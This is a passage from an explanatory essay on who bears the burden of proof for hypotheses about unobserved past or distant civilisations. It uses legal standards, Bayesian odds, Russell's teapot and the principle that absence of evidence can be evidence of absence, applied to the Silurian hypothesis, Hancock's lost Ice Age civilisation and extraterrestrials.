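# The burden of proof for hypotheses about unobserved past or distant civilisations

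## What is being claimed, and what is a burden of proof?

A burden of proof is the obligation on one side of a dispute to support its position. If that side fails, the other side's position stands. Courts assign such burdens by rule. Scientists and philosophers also argue over who bears them, but they have no judge to decide, and the argument is especially hard to end when it concerns a civilisation that nobody has observed. Sceptics point out that nobody has found a trace, meaning any present, observable effect of a past or distant civilisation. Defenders answer that nobody has looked in the right places, or that time would have erased the traces. Both points can be true, and the dispute is then about which position to accept in the meantime.

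Three kinds of civilisation come up in these disputes. The first is industrial but not human. Schmidt and Frank (2018), in *The Silurian Hypothesis*, asked whether one could have existed on Earth millions of years ago and whether geologists could detect it now. The name comes from a race of intelligent reptiles in *Doctor Who*. They define an industrial civilisation as one able to harness external energy sources at global scale, and they consider the period from about 400 million years ago, when complex life emerged on land, to about 4 million years ago. Human industry, by comparison, has lasted some 300 years. The astronomer Jason Wright (2017), in *Prior Indigenous Technological Species*, had already considered a broader category that included any vanished technological species native to the Solar System, with Earth, early Venus and early Mars as possible homes.

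A lost civilisation of the Ice Age would have been human and far more recent. Its best-known advocate is Graham Hancock, a journalist who has written books on the idea since the 1990s and presented it in the 2022 Netflix series *Ancient Apocalypse*. An archaeologist writing in the magazine *Sapiens* summarises the story as one in which a flood destroyed an advanced global culture, whose survivors taught agriculture, architecture and astronomy to other peoples. Hancock places the catastrophe in the Younger Dryas, a cold period that he dates from about 12,800 to 11,600 years ago.

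Extraterrestrial civilisations have the longest literary history. Lucian of Samosata wrote satirically about creatures on the Moon in the second century, and in 1895 the astronomer Percival Lowell argued in earnest for a civilisation on Mars. Modern estimates often start from an equation that the astronomer Frank Drake proposed in 1961. It calculates the number of civilisations in the Milky Way that are now releasing detectable signals by multiplying seven factors: the rate at which stars form, the fraction of stars with planets, the number of planets per star that could support life, the fractions of those on which life, then intelligence, then communications technology appear, and how long the signals last. According to Schmidt and Frank, astronomers have now determined the first three. For the other four, their only example is Earth. Researchers also look for alien artefacts in the Solar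 System, and in 1975 Michael Hart took the apparent lack of them as evidence that humanity is the only spacefaring civilisation in the Galaxy. Wright replies that nobody has searched well enough to rule such artefacts out.

### Possible, worth investigating, true

Someone who defends one of these hypotheses may be claiming that such a civilisation is possible, that the hypothesis deserves investigation, or that the civilisation existed or exists. Each claim needs a different kind of support, but people who argue about these hypotheses often fail to distinguish the three claims.

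A claim of possibility carries the lightest burden of proof, because its defender only has to show that the hypothesis is consistent with what people already know. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu (2011) make such a claim in *On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System* when they write that they "cannot preclude the possibility that extraterrestrials have visited the Solar System". Wright does too, concluding that earlier technological species "may have existed". To support this conclusion, Wright needs a believable way for a species to disappear, such as an asteroid impact or a self-inflicted climate catastrophe, and an account of how long its remains would last. Wright notes that over hundreds of millions of years or more, plate tectonics carries almost all the evidence down with the crust beneath it. None of this is a reason to think that such a species existed, and Wright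 does not present it as one.

A possibility can have a number attached and still be only a possibility. Schmidt and Frank report a 2016 calculation by Frank and Woodruff Sullivan of how improbable a technological civilisation would have to be, per habitable-zone planet, for ours to be the only one in cosmic history. The answer was between one in 10<sup>22</sup> and one in 10<sup>24</sup>. The calculation does not establish whether the real probability is above or below that threshold.

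Whether a hypothesis deserves investigation depends partly on how likely it is to be true, but also on the resources the inquiry would take and what people would learn from either result. Schmidt and Frank "strongly doubt" that any industrial civilisation preceded the human one, but they still recommend research, including work on how long plastics and synthetic chemicals survive in ocean sediment. The results would be useful even if no such civilisation existed, because they would show what traces present-day industry will leave. Philosophers of science call treating a hypothesis as worth investigating "pursuit" and distinguish it from "acceptance", which means believing the hypothesis.

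A claim that the civilisation really existed needs evidence that favours it over the rival explanations. Schmidt and Frank warn that an imagined civilisation can be made to fit almost any observation. They say researchers should therefore not invoke one until they have positive evidence, and that lacking a better explanation does not count as such evidence. A hypothesis can also be true without justifying a search. A species might have lived on Earth and left "no trace that we can ever discover", as Wright puts it, in which case searching for its remains would waste money.

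The dispute over Hancock shows how easily people move from one claim to another. In an interview that the Lex Fridman Podcast published as *Transcript for Graham Hancock*, Hancock denies having claimed to prove that the civilisation existed, and calls it a hypothesis that is "worthwhile to inquire" into. Taken at his word, he is asking for the hypothesis to be pursued. The Society for American Archaeology (2022), in an open letter to Netflix, had asked for disclaimers about the "unfounded suppositions" in his series, which is a complaint about how well he supports the story as an account of the past. To that extent the two sides are arguing about different things. But Hancock sometimes claims more than that the question is worth asking. He grants that the large areas archaeologists have never studied are "not on its own enough" to suggest a missing chapter. He then adds that peoples in the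 Americas, Egypt, India and Mesopotamia all believed in a journey of the soul along the Milky Way, and says he does not feel this can be a coincidence. That is an argument that something happened, so it has to be supported as a claim about the past.

### Who must show, and how much

Lawyers settle what a party has to prove before they ask which party has to prove it, and the same order would help here. Otis Fisk set out this order in 1927, and *Burdens of Production* (2022) takes it up again, but cautions that the two steps may depend on each other.

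The idea of a burden of proof takes much of its structure from the courts. Solum (1994), in *Presumptions and Transcendentalism*, distinguishes at least two ideas in the phrase. The burden of production is the requirement to raise an issue. The burden of persuasion is the requirement to convince the judge or jury once someone has raised it. This second burden includes the risk of nonpersuasion, which determines who loses if the evidence falls short, and the standard of proof, which determines how convincing the evidence must be. Below, "burden" refers to who must show something and "standard" to how much they must show.

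The U.S. Supreme Court case *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025) illustrates the difference between the burden of proof and the standard of proof. Sales representatives had sued a food distributor for unpaid overtime, and the company replied that they were "outside salesmen", whom the law exempts from overtime pay. The company had the burden of proving the exemption, but the parties disputed the standard. The lower courts had required "clear and convincing" evidence and found that the company had not supplied it. The Supreme Court held unanimously that a "preponderance of the evidence" was enough, meaning that the company's evidence need only outweigh the other side's. It sent the case back to be reconsidered under this lower standard, with the burden still on the company.

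Prosecutors in criminal trials must meet a higher standard than either of these, proof "beyond reasonable doubt". Walton (1988), in *Burden of Proof*, explains that the standard is higher because the law treats convicting an innocent person as a worse injustice than letting a guilty one go. In an ordinary civil case neither kind of mistake is plainly worse, and the preponderance standard splits the risk of error roughly evenly. Walton also cites the maxim "He who asserts must prove", along with many exceptions to it. How far the maxim holds outside the courtroom is a separate question.

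The burden of proof matters only under uncertainty. Solum observes that if the jury is sure what happened, it makes no difference who bore the burden. If the jury can learn nothing from the evidence, the burden alone decides the case. Between those extremes, the standard of proof determines whether the evidence is enough. Under the preponderance rule, a plaintiff whose story has exactly an even chance of being true still loses. Walton gives the example of a customer who says a dry cleaner has lost her dress. She has no receipt, and the cleaner's books contain no record of the dress. She loses because she had to prove that she handed it over. If the cleaner had been required to prove that she never brought it in, she might have won on the same evidence.

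A court has to decide and cannot, as Lewis Ross puts it in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof*, end its work with a "maybe", whereas archaeologists and astronomers can and do. Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford argued in 2007 that theorists had borrowed the burden of proof from law too freely, since people in a discussion often want only to raise or lower their confidence in a claim and have no threshold to reach. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) replies that the legal model fits everyday argument in some important ways but not in others. Hahn and Oaksford have a point about belief, at least, since a geologist who thinks an earlier industrial civilisation very improbable doesn't have to conclude that it never existed. But researchers still have to choose what goes into textbooks and which projects get money, and those choices do look like verdicts.

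### Prior odds and likelihood ratios

We need probability to express confidence that rises and falls. We can assign a probability to the existence of a past civilisation even though it either existed or did not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) explains, in the case of crimes, that the probability measures how strongly the available evidence entitles someone to believe a statement, so it can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 even when the event is over.

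The prior probability of a hypothesis is how probable it is before one counts the evidence in question. The posterior probability is how probable it is afterwards. What carries a person from one to the other is the likelihood ratio: how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. The arithmetic is simplest in odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so that a probability of 1 in 5 becomes odds of 1 to 4. The odds form of Bayes' theorem then reads

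posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

or, with H for the hypothesis and E for the evidence,

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not-}H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not-}H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not-}H)}$$

where the upright bar means "given".

Suppose a driver returns to a large car park and finds that the bay where she remembers leaving her car is empty. Say that thieves take one in every thousand cars left there for the day, so the prior odds of theft are 1 to 999. If her car was stolen, it is certain to be missing from that bay. If it wasn't, she must have the wrong bay in mind, a mistake she makes one time in twenty. The car's absence from the bay is therefore 20 times more probable if it was stolen than if it wasn't (a likelihood ratio of 1/0.05). Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of 20 to 999, so the probability of theft is still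 only about 2%.

The prosecutor's fallacy is the mistake of treating the probability of the evidence given innocence as the probability of innocence given the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a blood sample that matches a defendant, where an unconnected person would match by chance 5% of the time. If the prior probability that the defendant was the source is 1%, the match raises it to about 17%, rather than the 95% that someone committing the fallacy would conclude.

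The driver then sees broken glass in the bay. Suppose she would find glass there three times in ten after a theft, and one time in a hundred if she had merely come to the wrong bay. This second likelihood ratio is 30. As long as the new probabilities already take the empty bay into account, she can multiply again, which gives odds of 600 to 999, or a probability of about 38%. The preponderance standard, on its usual probabilistic reading, requires more than 50%, so she has not yet shown that anyone stole her car. In a rougher district, where thieves take one car in a hundred, the same evidence would give odds of 600 to 99, or about 86%. Two people who agree on every likelihood ratio can therefore still disagree about the conclusion because they started from different priors.

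Walton describes a Canadian television programme, *The Great Debate*, that scored its speakers by audience votes taken before and after they spoke. The speaker who shifted the audience won, even if most of the audience still sided with the opponent. By that rule, the broken glass would win the debate for the theft hypothesis, but it would not meet a civil court's standard of proof. Someone who says that the evidence "supports" a lost civilisation could mean either that it makes the hypothesis more likely than before or that it meets a standard like the court's, so the claim needs clarifying.

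Sometimes the evidence is equally likely under both hypotheses. In the British case of Sally Clark, whose two infant sons died in similar circumstances, a paediatrician put the chance of two natural deaths at 1 in 73 million, and the jury convicted her of murder. An appeal later overturned the conviction. The calculation wrongly treated the two deaths as independent. The result also had to be compared with the probability of a double murder, which is tiny too, because both boys would have died under either explanation. The likelihood ratio of the deaths was therefore 1, and the odds of murder depended only on the prior odds.

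The driver could look up her prior in police records, but no such records exist for civilisations on other planets or in the Cretaceous. Solum calls uncertainty "risk" when people can estimate the probabilities and "ignorance" when they cannot, and shows that treating every possibility as equally likely does not remedy ignorance, because the answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities. If the possibilities are that Earth had an earlier industrial civilisation or that it did not, each has a probability of one half. If they are instead no civilisation, one before the first dinosaurs and one after the first dinosaurs, the probability that there was a civilisation rises to two thirds without any new evidence.

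## Does the burden always fall on whoever says that something exists?

Read literally, the maxim "He who asserts must prove" puts a burden both on someone who says that an unobserved civilisation existed and on someone who says that humans are the first industrial species on Earth, because both have asserted something. Bodlović (2020), in *On Presumptions, Burdens of Proof, and Explanations*, notes that this even split can look like the simple answer whenever both parties to a discussion hold a position. People who use the maxim to burden only one side must have something narrower in mind. Bodlović finds that they may mean whoever spoke first, said something controversial, or made a positive claim.

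What people should believe can't depend much on who spoke first. If an archaeologist opens a lecture by denying that an advanced Ice Age culture existed, she has spoken first, but the evidence would be the same if a listener had asked about the culture before she began. Courts can put the burden on whoever brings a case because that person is asking the court to do something.

### Positive and negative claims

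The rule about positive claims is more popular, especially among sceptics. Pigliucci and Boudry (2013), in *Prove it! The Burden of Proof Game in Science vs. Pseudoscience Disputes*, side with the sceptics on most of the substance but reject this rule. Anyone can turn a positive claim into a negative one by rewording it. "Some species before ours built an industry" means the same as "it is not true that every species before ours lacked one". In logical notation,

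$$\exists x\,A(x) \;\equiv\; \neg\forall x\,\neg A(x)$$

where the left side reads "there is some *x* that is *A*" and the right side reads "it is not the case that every *x* is not *A*". The trick works in the other direction too. "Humans built the first cities" sounds positive, yet it denies that anyone built a city earlier. If the burden followed the wording, either side could get rid of it by rephrasing.

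Pigliucci and Boudry also give a counterexample to a version of the rule that puts the burden on whoever says a thing exists, however they word the claim. Historians say that the Nazis used the poison gas Zyklon B in concentration camps, and Holocaust deniers say that they did not. The historians are claiming that something existed, but the burden now lies on the deniers because the historians have already supplied their evidence. Believers in alien spacecraft or psychic forces do usually make the positive claim in their disputes, but according to Pigliucci and Boudry, that is not why they carry the burden.

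The rule makes some practical sense, because a single find could prove that a lost civilisation existed, whereas proving that it didn't might take a search of the whole planet. Russell (1956) overstated the difficulty when he wrote in a letter that "To prove non-existence is almost always impossible." Philosophy Now's *Wheres The Evidence* calls the slogan "you can't prove a negative" generally false. How hard a negative claim is to prove depends mostly on how much must be searched. People can prove that they aren't carrying a million dollars by turning out their pockets, but to prove that no alien spacecraft has ever landed, they would need to have watched the entire surface of the Earth without a break.

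When the search is large, it is often quicker to let the side that claims existence go first. The argumentation theorists Frans van Eemeren and Peter Houtlosser propose this order, but they still give both sides a burden. Bodlović describes another practical rule, which puts the burden on whoever can reach the evidence most easily. If David and Luke disagree about who paid for the last round of drinks, and Luke has the receipt in his pocket, Luke should produce it even though David started the argument. Such rules help people decide who should speak or search first, but not what to believe while the search is unfinished.

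### The accepted view and Russell's teapot

Perhaps, then, the burden lies on whoever challenges the accepted view. The American sceptic Michael Shermer gives a version of this rule, in which anyone who makes an extraordinary claim must show the experts and the public that it is more valid than what almost everyone else believes. Under this rule, Hancock bears the burden of proof for the lost Ice Age civilisation. But people's acceptance of a view counts for only as much as their reasons for accepting it.

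The philosopher Bertrand Russell (1952) made that point with a teapot in *Is There a God?*, an essay that a London magazine commissioned but never printed. He complained that religious people expected sceptics to disprove "received dogmas". Suppose, he wrote, that he claimed a china teapot was orbiting the Sun between Earth and Mars, too small for any telescope to reveal. Nobody could disprove this, but it would be nonsense to conclude that nobody may doubt it. If people read about the teapot in ancient books and were taught as children to believe in it, they would think doubters eccentric, but they would have no more evidence for it than before.

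Russell's teapot is a convincing argument that we shouldn't believe a claim just because nobody can refute it. Some people go further and conclude that anyone who lacks evidence for a thing should believe it does not exist. Sharlow, in *The End of the Teapot Argument for Atheism*, objects that this only seems right because Russell chose a teapot. Suppose the object were an oblong rock with two craters. Perhaps nobody has observed such a rock, but space contains so many rocks, in so many shapes, that it would be surprising if there were none. Similarly, a sensible person would neither firmly believe nor firmly deny that an unknown bird the size of a sparrow lives deep in the Amazon jungle.

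The teapot is different because we know where teapots come from. A china one could reach that orbit only if people had put it there or some freak event had thrown it off the Earth, so its prior probability is tiny. The lack of telescope sightings isn't evidence either way, because telescopes would miss the teapot even if it were there, which makes the likelihood ratio 1. Garvey (2010), in *Absence of evidence, evidence of absence and the atheist's teapot*, likewise argues that the analogy relies on assumptions about prior plausibility. He also objects that someone who denies the teapot can agree with a believer about every other feature of the world, whereas an atheist is committed to a different explanation from the theist's of why the universe exists and is as it is.

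Both objections apply to unobserved civilisations. Planets are common, so a distant civilisation has some support that the teapot lacks. But nobody knows how often life and technology arise on planets, so such a civilisation could be as likely as the cratered rock or as unlikely as the teapot. An industrial species in the deep past is like the teapot in Garvey's sense, because someone could believe in it and still accept almost all of geologists' current account of Earth's history. Hancock's civilisation is different, because if its survivors taught other peoples to farm and build, the usual account of how farming and building began is wrong. Archaeologists who reject his story must therefore support their own account, not just find fault with his.

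### The less plausible view

Pigliucci and Boudry put the burden on whichever side's claim is less plausible given what both sides already know. They call this an evidential burden, in contrast to a prudential burden, which also depends on how harmful each possible mistake would be. The side with the lower prior has to supply evidence with a likelihood ratio high enough to offset that lower prior. The rule accounts for the Zyklon B case. It also explains why it often works to put the burden on the challenger or the person who makes the positive claim, since new theories and exotic objects are usually less plausible than what people already believe.

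The burden can move as knowledge grows. When climate scientists first proposed that humans were warming the planet, it was reasonable to ask them for proof. They have since provided it, and Pigliucci and Boudry argue that the burden now lies on people who deny it.

They describe this as a change in the global burden, a term they take from the legal theorist Henry Prakken and his colleagues. The global burden concerns what a party ultimately wants to establish, while local burdens concern particular claims made along the way. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* finds the same distinction in Walton's work. Pigliucci and Boudry say that the global burden stays fixed throughout a discussion, which seems to conflict with their climate example. The best way to reconcile the two is to suppose that the burden stays fixed within one discussion but can change by the time people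 take up the question again.

Local burdens fall on both sides. Climate deniers who say that scientists invented the consensus to protect their funding have to support that accusation, even if they otherwise only want to raise doubts. So does anyone who says that archaeologists ignore evidence to protect their careers. An archaeologist who says that a supposed ancient wall is a natural rock formation takes on a local burden too. Even if she fails to meet it, the people who believe in a lost civilisation still have the global burden of showing that there was one, and winning the argument about the wall is not enough to meet it.

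All of this assumes that people can agree on what is plausible. Pigliucci and Boudry imagine a ufologist who has read about so many UFO sightings that he now thinks any unexplained one is probably an alien craft. Probability theory alone doesn't rule out his view, because it requires only that his probabilities be consistent, for example that those of a statement and its negation add up to 1. But if people could choose any prior probabilities they liked, each side in a dispute could choose ones that put the burden of proof on the other.

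Pigliucci and Boudry therefore look for priors that people can share. Objective priors exist in a few fields, such as population genetics, but not for most fringe claims, so for those Pigliucci and Boudry rely on agreement among the relevant experts. They say that most astronomers find it quite plausible that life has evolved on other planets but exceedingly improbable that aliens have crossed interstellar space to reach Earth, so the burden of proof falls on the ufologist.

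Ufologists could reply that they are the experts on UFOs and that they agree aliens are visiting. Pigliucci and Boudry answer that the relevant experts are the scientists in the "established club", whom the ufologists have failed to convince. This won't persuade anyone who thinks the club chooses its members badly. It would be better to cite the experts' record on questions where they could have been shown to be wrong, such as when archaeologists date a site by two independent methods and get the same answer. Enthusiasts could then earn the same trust by building a similar record.

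Expert opinion has another weakness as a source of priors. If you asked archaeologists today how probable a lost Ice Age civilisation is, they would already take into account that excavations haven't found one. Someone who used their answer as a prior, and then counted the lack of traces against the hypothesis, would count the same evidence twice.

On some questions, experts have no settled view. Schmidt and Frank strongly doubt that an industrial species preceded ours, but they are only two scientists, and no discipline has data on how often evolution produces industry. Pigliucci and Boudry suggest in a footnote that when experts are silent, the burden arguably rests on whoever makes the "new or interesting claim". This is close to the rule about challenging the accepted view, which is hardest to justify in such cases because, without expert knowledge, it is unclear why the new claim should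 be less probable.

### Having evidence and giving it

Hahn and Oaksford object that people in a discussion often have no threshold to reach, and this objection applies to all these rules. Suppose a discovery raises a geologist's probability that an earlier industrial species existed from one in a million to one in ten thousand. She has learned something important, and it is hard to see what she would add by asking whether anyone had met a burden of proof.

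Some arguments outside court do have a threshold, however. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* uses an example from the American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore, in which a property owner wants a third party to invest in his property and someone else opposes it. If the third party remains in doubt, he keeps his money, and the opponent wins without having to say anything. An archaeologist who asks a foundation to pay for an excavation is in the same position as the property owner.

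*Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness* (Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster, 2012) offers a more general answer by separating two burdens. An attitudinal burden requires you to have enough evidence for what you think, while a dialectical burden requires you to provide evidence in a discussion. The paper compares the evidence to a visa, which a foreigner needs for her whole stay but has to show only on certain occasions, such as at the airport.

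When truth is all that matters, they argue, the attitudinal burden is the same for both sides. The probabilities that a civilisation existed and that it did not exist add up to 1, so evidence that raises one lowers the other by the same amount. If you need to be 95% sure before saying that the Galaxy has other technological civilisations, you need to be just as sure before saying that it has none. At 60% you should say neither. Hahn and Oaksford are largely right on this point, and Aijaz and colleagues say they could agree with them that attitudinal burdens are of little use unless someone has to act.

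Even when both sides must meet the same standard, though, one may need more new evidence than the other. What people already know may have brought one side most of the way to 95% before the discussion starts. Pigliucci and Boudry's evidential burden refers to the further evidence the other side needs, so their account is compatible with an equal attitudinal burden.

Dialectical burdens are often unequal, even among people who care only about the truth, because nobody has time to investigate everything. Aijaz and colleagues imagine someone who says that the Crimean War was faked. It would be inefficient for historians to try to disprove this, particularly as the person could dismiss any document they produced as part of the fake. So it makes sense to ask for the person's reasons first. Those reasons need not amount to proof. Having heard it from an expert or a government leak might be enough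 to oblige the historians to respond.

Sometimes it is more efficient for the doubter to argue first. Aijaz and colleagues point out that people are quick to believe sensational rumours, so it can be best to rebut a rumour at once, before its source has defended it. The Society for American Archaeology did not need to disprove Hancock's story to doubt it, but it had good reason to respond to a series that Netflix was showing to the public.

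Bodlović identifies a third obligation, the burden of explanation. In one example, Diane says the Earth is a globe and Steve says it is a disc. Diane could cite any amount of well-known evidence, but Steve evidently rejects it, so she can only guess what might persuade him. Bodlović argues that Steve must therefore give either an argument or an explanation of why he disagrees. If he explains that the government fabricated the evidence, Diane won't be convinced, but she will know what to argue about. She could point out, for instance, that a government willing to fabricate evidence might equally have invented the flat Earth theory as a distraction.

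This obligation would improve many arguments about lost civilisations. Someone who rejects the archaeologists' account of the Ice Age might think that their dates are wrong, that they have dug in the wrong places, or that the remains have perished. Archaeologists would answer each objection differently, so they can't answer until they know which one the person has in mind. Such an explanation isn't evidence, though, so Steve still has to show that the Earth is flat if he wants to win the argument.

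### Extraordinary claims

The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised the saying "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" in his 1979 book *Broca's Brain*. The sociologist Marcello Truzzi had written in 1975 that an extraordinary claim requires "extraordinary proof". Deming (2016), in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, traces the idea to eighteenth-century arguments about miracles. David Hume held that the more unusual an event is, the less weight we should give to testimony that it happened. A miracle would break a law of nature, so a report of one has to be weighed against all the experience that supports the law. Pierre-Simon Laplace later described extraordinary events in terms of probability, using the example of drawing the only black ball from an urn that also contains 999,999 white ones.

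We can add a witness to Laplace's urn. She sees one ball drawn, and she reports colours correctly 999 times in 1,000, whichever colour the ball is. She says that it was black. The prior odds were about one to a million, and her report is about 1,000 times more probable if the ball was black than if it was white. The posterior odds are therefore

$$\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} \times 1{,}000 = \frac{1}{1{,}000}$$

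so the ball was almost certainly white, even though the witness is excellent. In a million draws she would see the black ball about once, but she would also mistake a white ball for a black one about a thousand times.

A second, equally reliable witness who also reported black would bring the odds to about even. A third would make them about 1,000 to one in favour of black. Several pieces of fairly ordinary evidence can therefore add up to extraordinary evidence, as long as they are independent. If bad light misled all three witnesses in the same way, the second and third reports would add very little.

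The blog essay *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence (ECREE), Part 1* (2012) defends this Bayesian reading of Sagan's maxim, in which a lower prior probability requires a higher likelihood ratio. On this reading, a report can be believable even when the prior is low. Suppose the balls are numbered 1 to 1,000,000 and the same witness says that she saw number 421,007. The prior odds are again about one to a million, but this time we should believe her. If she had misread the ball, she could have named any of the other numbers, so the chance that she would name this one by mistake is about one in a billion (assuming that her mistakes are spread evenly). The posterior odds are about 1,000 to one that she is right. The black ball is harder to believe in because every mistake about a white ball produces the same report. Claims about lost civilisations are more like the black ball,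 since people can misread natural rocks in many ways and still conclude that somebody built them.

Deming complains that Sagan never defined "extraordinary" and that people now use the maxim to dismiss any idea outside the mainstream. One of his examples is the hypothesis that a comet or asteroid struck North America about 12,900 years ago and caused the Younger Dryas, the cold period in which Hancock places his catastrophe. Its supporters cited glass and carbon spherules, iridium and signs of widespread wildfires in sediments from that time. Two critics called it an extraordinary claim that required extraordinary evidence. Researchers still dispute the impact, but Deming is right that calling a claim extraordinary does not rebut the evidence for it.

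Deming's own definition is less convincing. He calls a claim extraordinary only if a huge number of observations contradict that exact claim. The claim that a piece of lead hung in the air when released would be extraordinary. The claim that people could build a flying machine was not, because the heavy objects everyone had seen fall did not have wings and engines. This is a fair warning against careless comparisons, but by the same definition Russell's teapot would not be extraordinary either, because nobody has inspected its orbit. Our general knowledge of how things come about can make a claim improbable even if nobody has tested it directly.

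Deming also takes Hume to mean that if people have seen lead fall a million times, it would take a million and one observations to establish that it can hang in the air. The odds formula weighs evidence by its likelihood ratio instead of counting observations on each side. If the prior odds are one to a million, a single piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio above a million makes the claim more probable than not.

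People often disagree about the prior, which is a harder problem. The table shows the odds that three people would reach from the same evidence.

| Prior odds | After evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 | After evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | 10 to 1 (91%) | 10,000 to 1 (99.99%) |
| 1 to 10,000 | 1 to 10 (9%) | 100 to 1 (99%) |
| 1 to 1,000,000 | 1 to 1,000 (0.1%) | 1 to 1 (50%) |

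With a likelihood ratio of 1,000, the first person should think that the civilisation probably existed and the other two should not, though none of them has made a mistake in reasoning. "Extraordinary" therefore has no fixed meaning in a dispute like this, because how much evidence a claim needs depends on its prior probability, and the parties disagree about that.

People who disagree about the prior odds can still make progress if they agree on the likelihood ratio. Evidence with a ratio of 1,000 should lead anyone who started with odds better than one to 1,000 to think the claim more likely than not. They can then argue about whether the prior odds were better than that, instead of whether the evidence is extraordinary. For an Ice Age civilisation, what archaeologists know about the people of the period bears on that question. For civilisations around other stars, serious estimates of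 how common they are differ so widely that the parties may not be able to settle it.

The only priors that no evidence can change are 0 and 1. Multiplying odds of zero by any likelihood ratio gives zero, so a sceptic who starts at zero could never learn of a civilisation that did exist. Pigliucci and Boudry are very doubtful about alien visitors, but they do not rule them out. They accept that even a sceptic would have to believe in aliens if they made a televised visit to the United Nations headquarters.

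## When does finding nothing count as evidence of absence?

The saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is false as a general rule, though it is good advice in some circumstances. Defenders of an unobserved civilisation often use it to answer sceptics who point to the lack of traces. Carl Sagan and Ann Druyan made it popular in a 1995 book, and Donald Rumsfeld, then US defence secretary, used it in 2002 about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq.

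### Glaciers and Hittites

Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, traces the saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" to an argument between Victorian geologists. Parts of England have boulders made of rock that does not occur nearby. Most geologists thought that glaciers had carried them there, but in 1894 Henry Howorth suggested in a letter to *Nature* that Danish pirates had brought some of them as anchors. A glacier leaves a ridge of debris, called a terminal moraine, where its front stops advancing, and Howorth asked where the moraine was if a huge glacier had moved the boulders. Thomas Sheppard replied in 1895 that someone had already identified a possible one. He added that there could have been an ice sheet even without a moraine, and quoted the saying as a remark by the geologist Dugald Bell.

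Two years later, Bell himself argued from absence. Some geologists thought that the sea had once covered the land and that floating ice had dropped the boulders as it melted. Bell objected that such a sea "should have left traces of itself in innumerable localities all over the country". He attributed the few supposed traces his opponents could cite to another cause, and he rejected the excuse that glaciers had later scraped the rest away. This may be consistent with his earlier position, because a single moraine could easily fail to form or survive, whereas a sea that covered much of the country would have left many kinds of trace in many places.

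Other writers had made similar remarks earlier. O'Toole's 2014 post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, *completing "absence of evidence..."*, quotes an 1891 contributor to the *Live Stock Journal* who distinguished absence of evidence from evidence of absence. In 1887, the missionary William Wright had said in *The Empire of the Hittites* that "the absence of evidence is not evidence".

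William Wright was defending a civilisation that historians really had overlooked, the Hittites. They appear in the Bible, but many scholars had dismissed those passages as unhistorical until others deciphered Egyptian and Assyrian inscriptions that described the same people. Critics still doubted the biblical story that Hittites had lived as far south as Hebron, because the inscriptions hardly mentioned them there. Wright answered that the Egyptian inscriptions recorded military campaigns, in which the armies met Hittites at Megiddo and Kadesh but never went to Hebron. The Egyptians would therefore have written nothing about Hittites in Hebron whether or not any lived there.

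Like Bell, he argued from the traces he expected to find. He thought a literate people with neighbours like Egypt and Assyria was unlikely to have vanished without leaving writing of its own. In 1872 he travelled from Damascus to Hamah, in Syria, to make casts of mysterious inscriptions, and he proposed that they were Hittite. By 1884 he had published eighteen plates of such inscriptions.

### Why a failed search counts

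Let H be the hypothesis that a civilisation existed, and let E be the event that a particular search finds a trace of it. Before the search, the probability of H must be an average of the two probabilities it could have afterwards, weighted by how likely each result is:

$$P(H) = P(E)\,P(H \mid E) + P(\text{not-}E)\,P(H \mid \text{not-}E)$$

If finding a trace would raise the probability of H, finding nothing must lower it, because the probability before the search is an average of the probabilities after each outcome, weighted by how likely that outcome is. Suppose a geologist gives H a probability of 10%. She thinks the search has a 5% chance of finding something, and that a find would raise H to 90%. Finding nothing must then lower H to about 5.8% for the average to be 10%.

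The essay *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* applies this result to testimony that Earl Warren, later governor of California, gave at a congressional hearing in February 1942. When a questioner pointed out that Japanese Americans had so far committed no sabotage, Warren called this "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". He took it to mean that they were waiting for the right moment. Plotters might wait, but people who are not plotting are even less likely to commit sabotage. The lack of sabotage was therefore evidence against a plot, though perhaps only weak evidence.

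Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, uses the term "risk principle" for the theorem that any experiment that could support a hypothesis could also count against it. If the discovery of a sunken city would support the hypothesis of a lost civilisation, then a search in which divers find nothing must count against that hypothesis, at least slightly.

Whether finding nothing counts as evidence of absence depends on some conditions, which Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, explains with the example of bear tracks in the snow around a cabin. Seeing no tracks is evidence that no bear has visited if you weren't already certain that one had, and if tracks are more probable with a visit than without one, given everything else you know. If a friend staying at the cabin always covers up bear tracks, you would see none in either case, so their absence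 is not evidence. People who say that rising seas or plate tectonics destroyed every trace of a civilisation are making a similar claim. If they were right, the lack of traces would not be evidence against the civilisation, but they need some reason to think that the traces were destroyed. It must also have been possible for the search either to find something or to find nothing. This condition gets complicated when one outcome would leave nobody to observe it, as in the philosopher Elliott Sober's example of a prisoner facing a firing squad.

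Stephens treats finding nothing as evidence of absence only when someone has looked. If you stay indoors with the curtains closed, you will see no tracks whether or not a bear has come. Strevens likewise excludes a fossil-hunting expedition whose truck broke down on the way to the site. In these cases, absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. The phrase "there is no evidence" doesn't show whether anyone has looked, since a company could say it about a drug's side effects after testing the drug on thousands of people or on nobody.

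Hancock often points to regions that archaeologists have never studied. The lack of finds there isn't evidence for or against the civilisation he proposes. How strongly the lack of finds elsewhere counts against it depends on how widespread he says it was. Excavations so far could all have missed a culture confined to one valley, but a culture that travelled the world should have left something in the places where archaeologists have dug. Pointing to unstudied regions doesn't explain why they found nothing in those places.

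### How much a failed search counts

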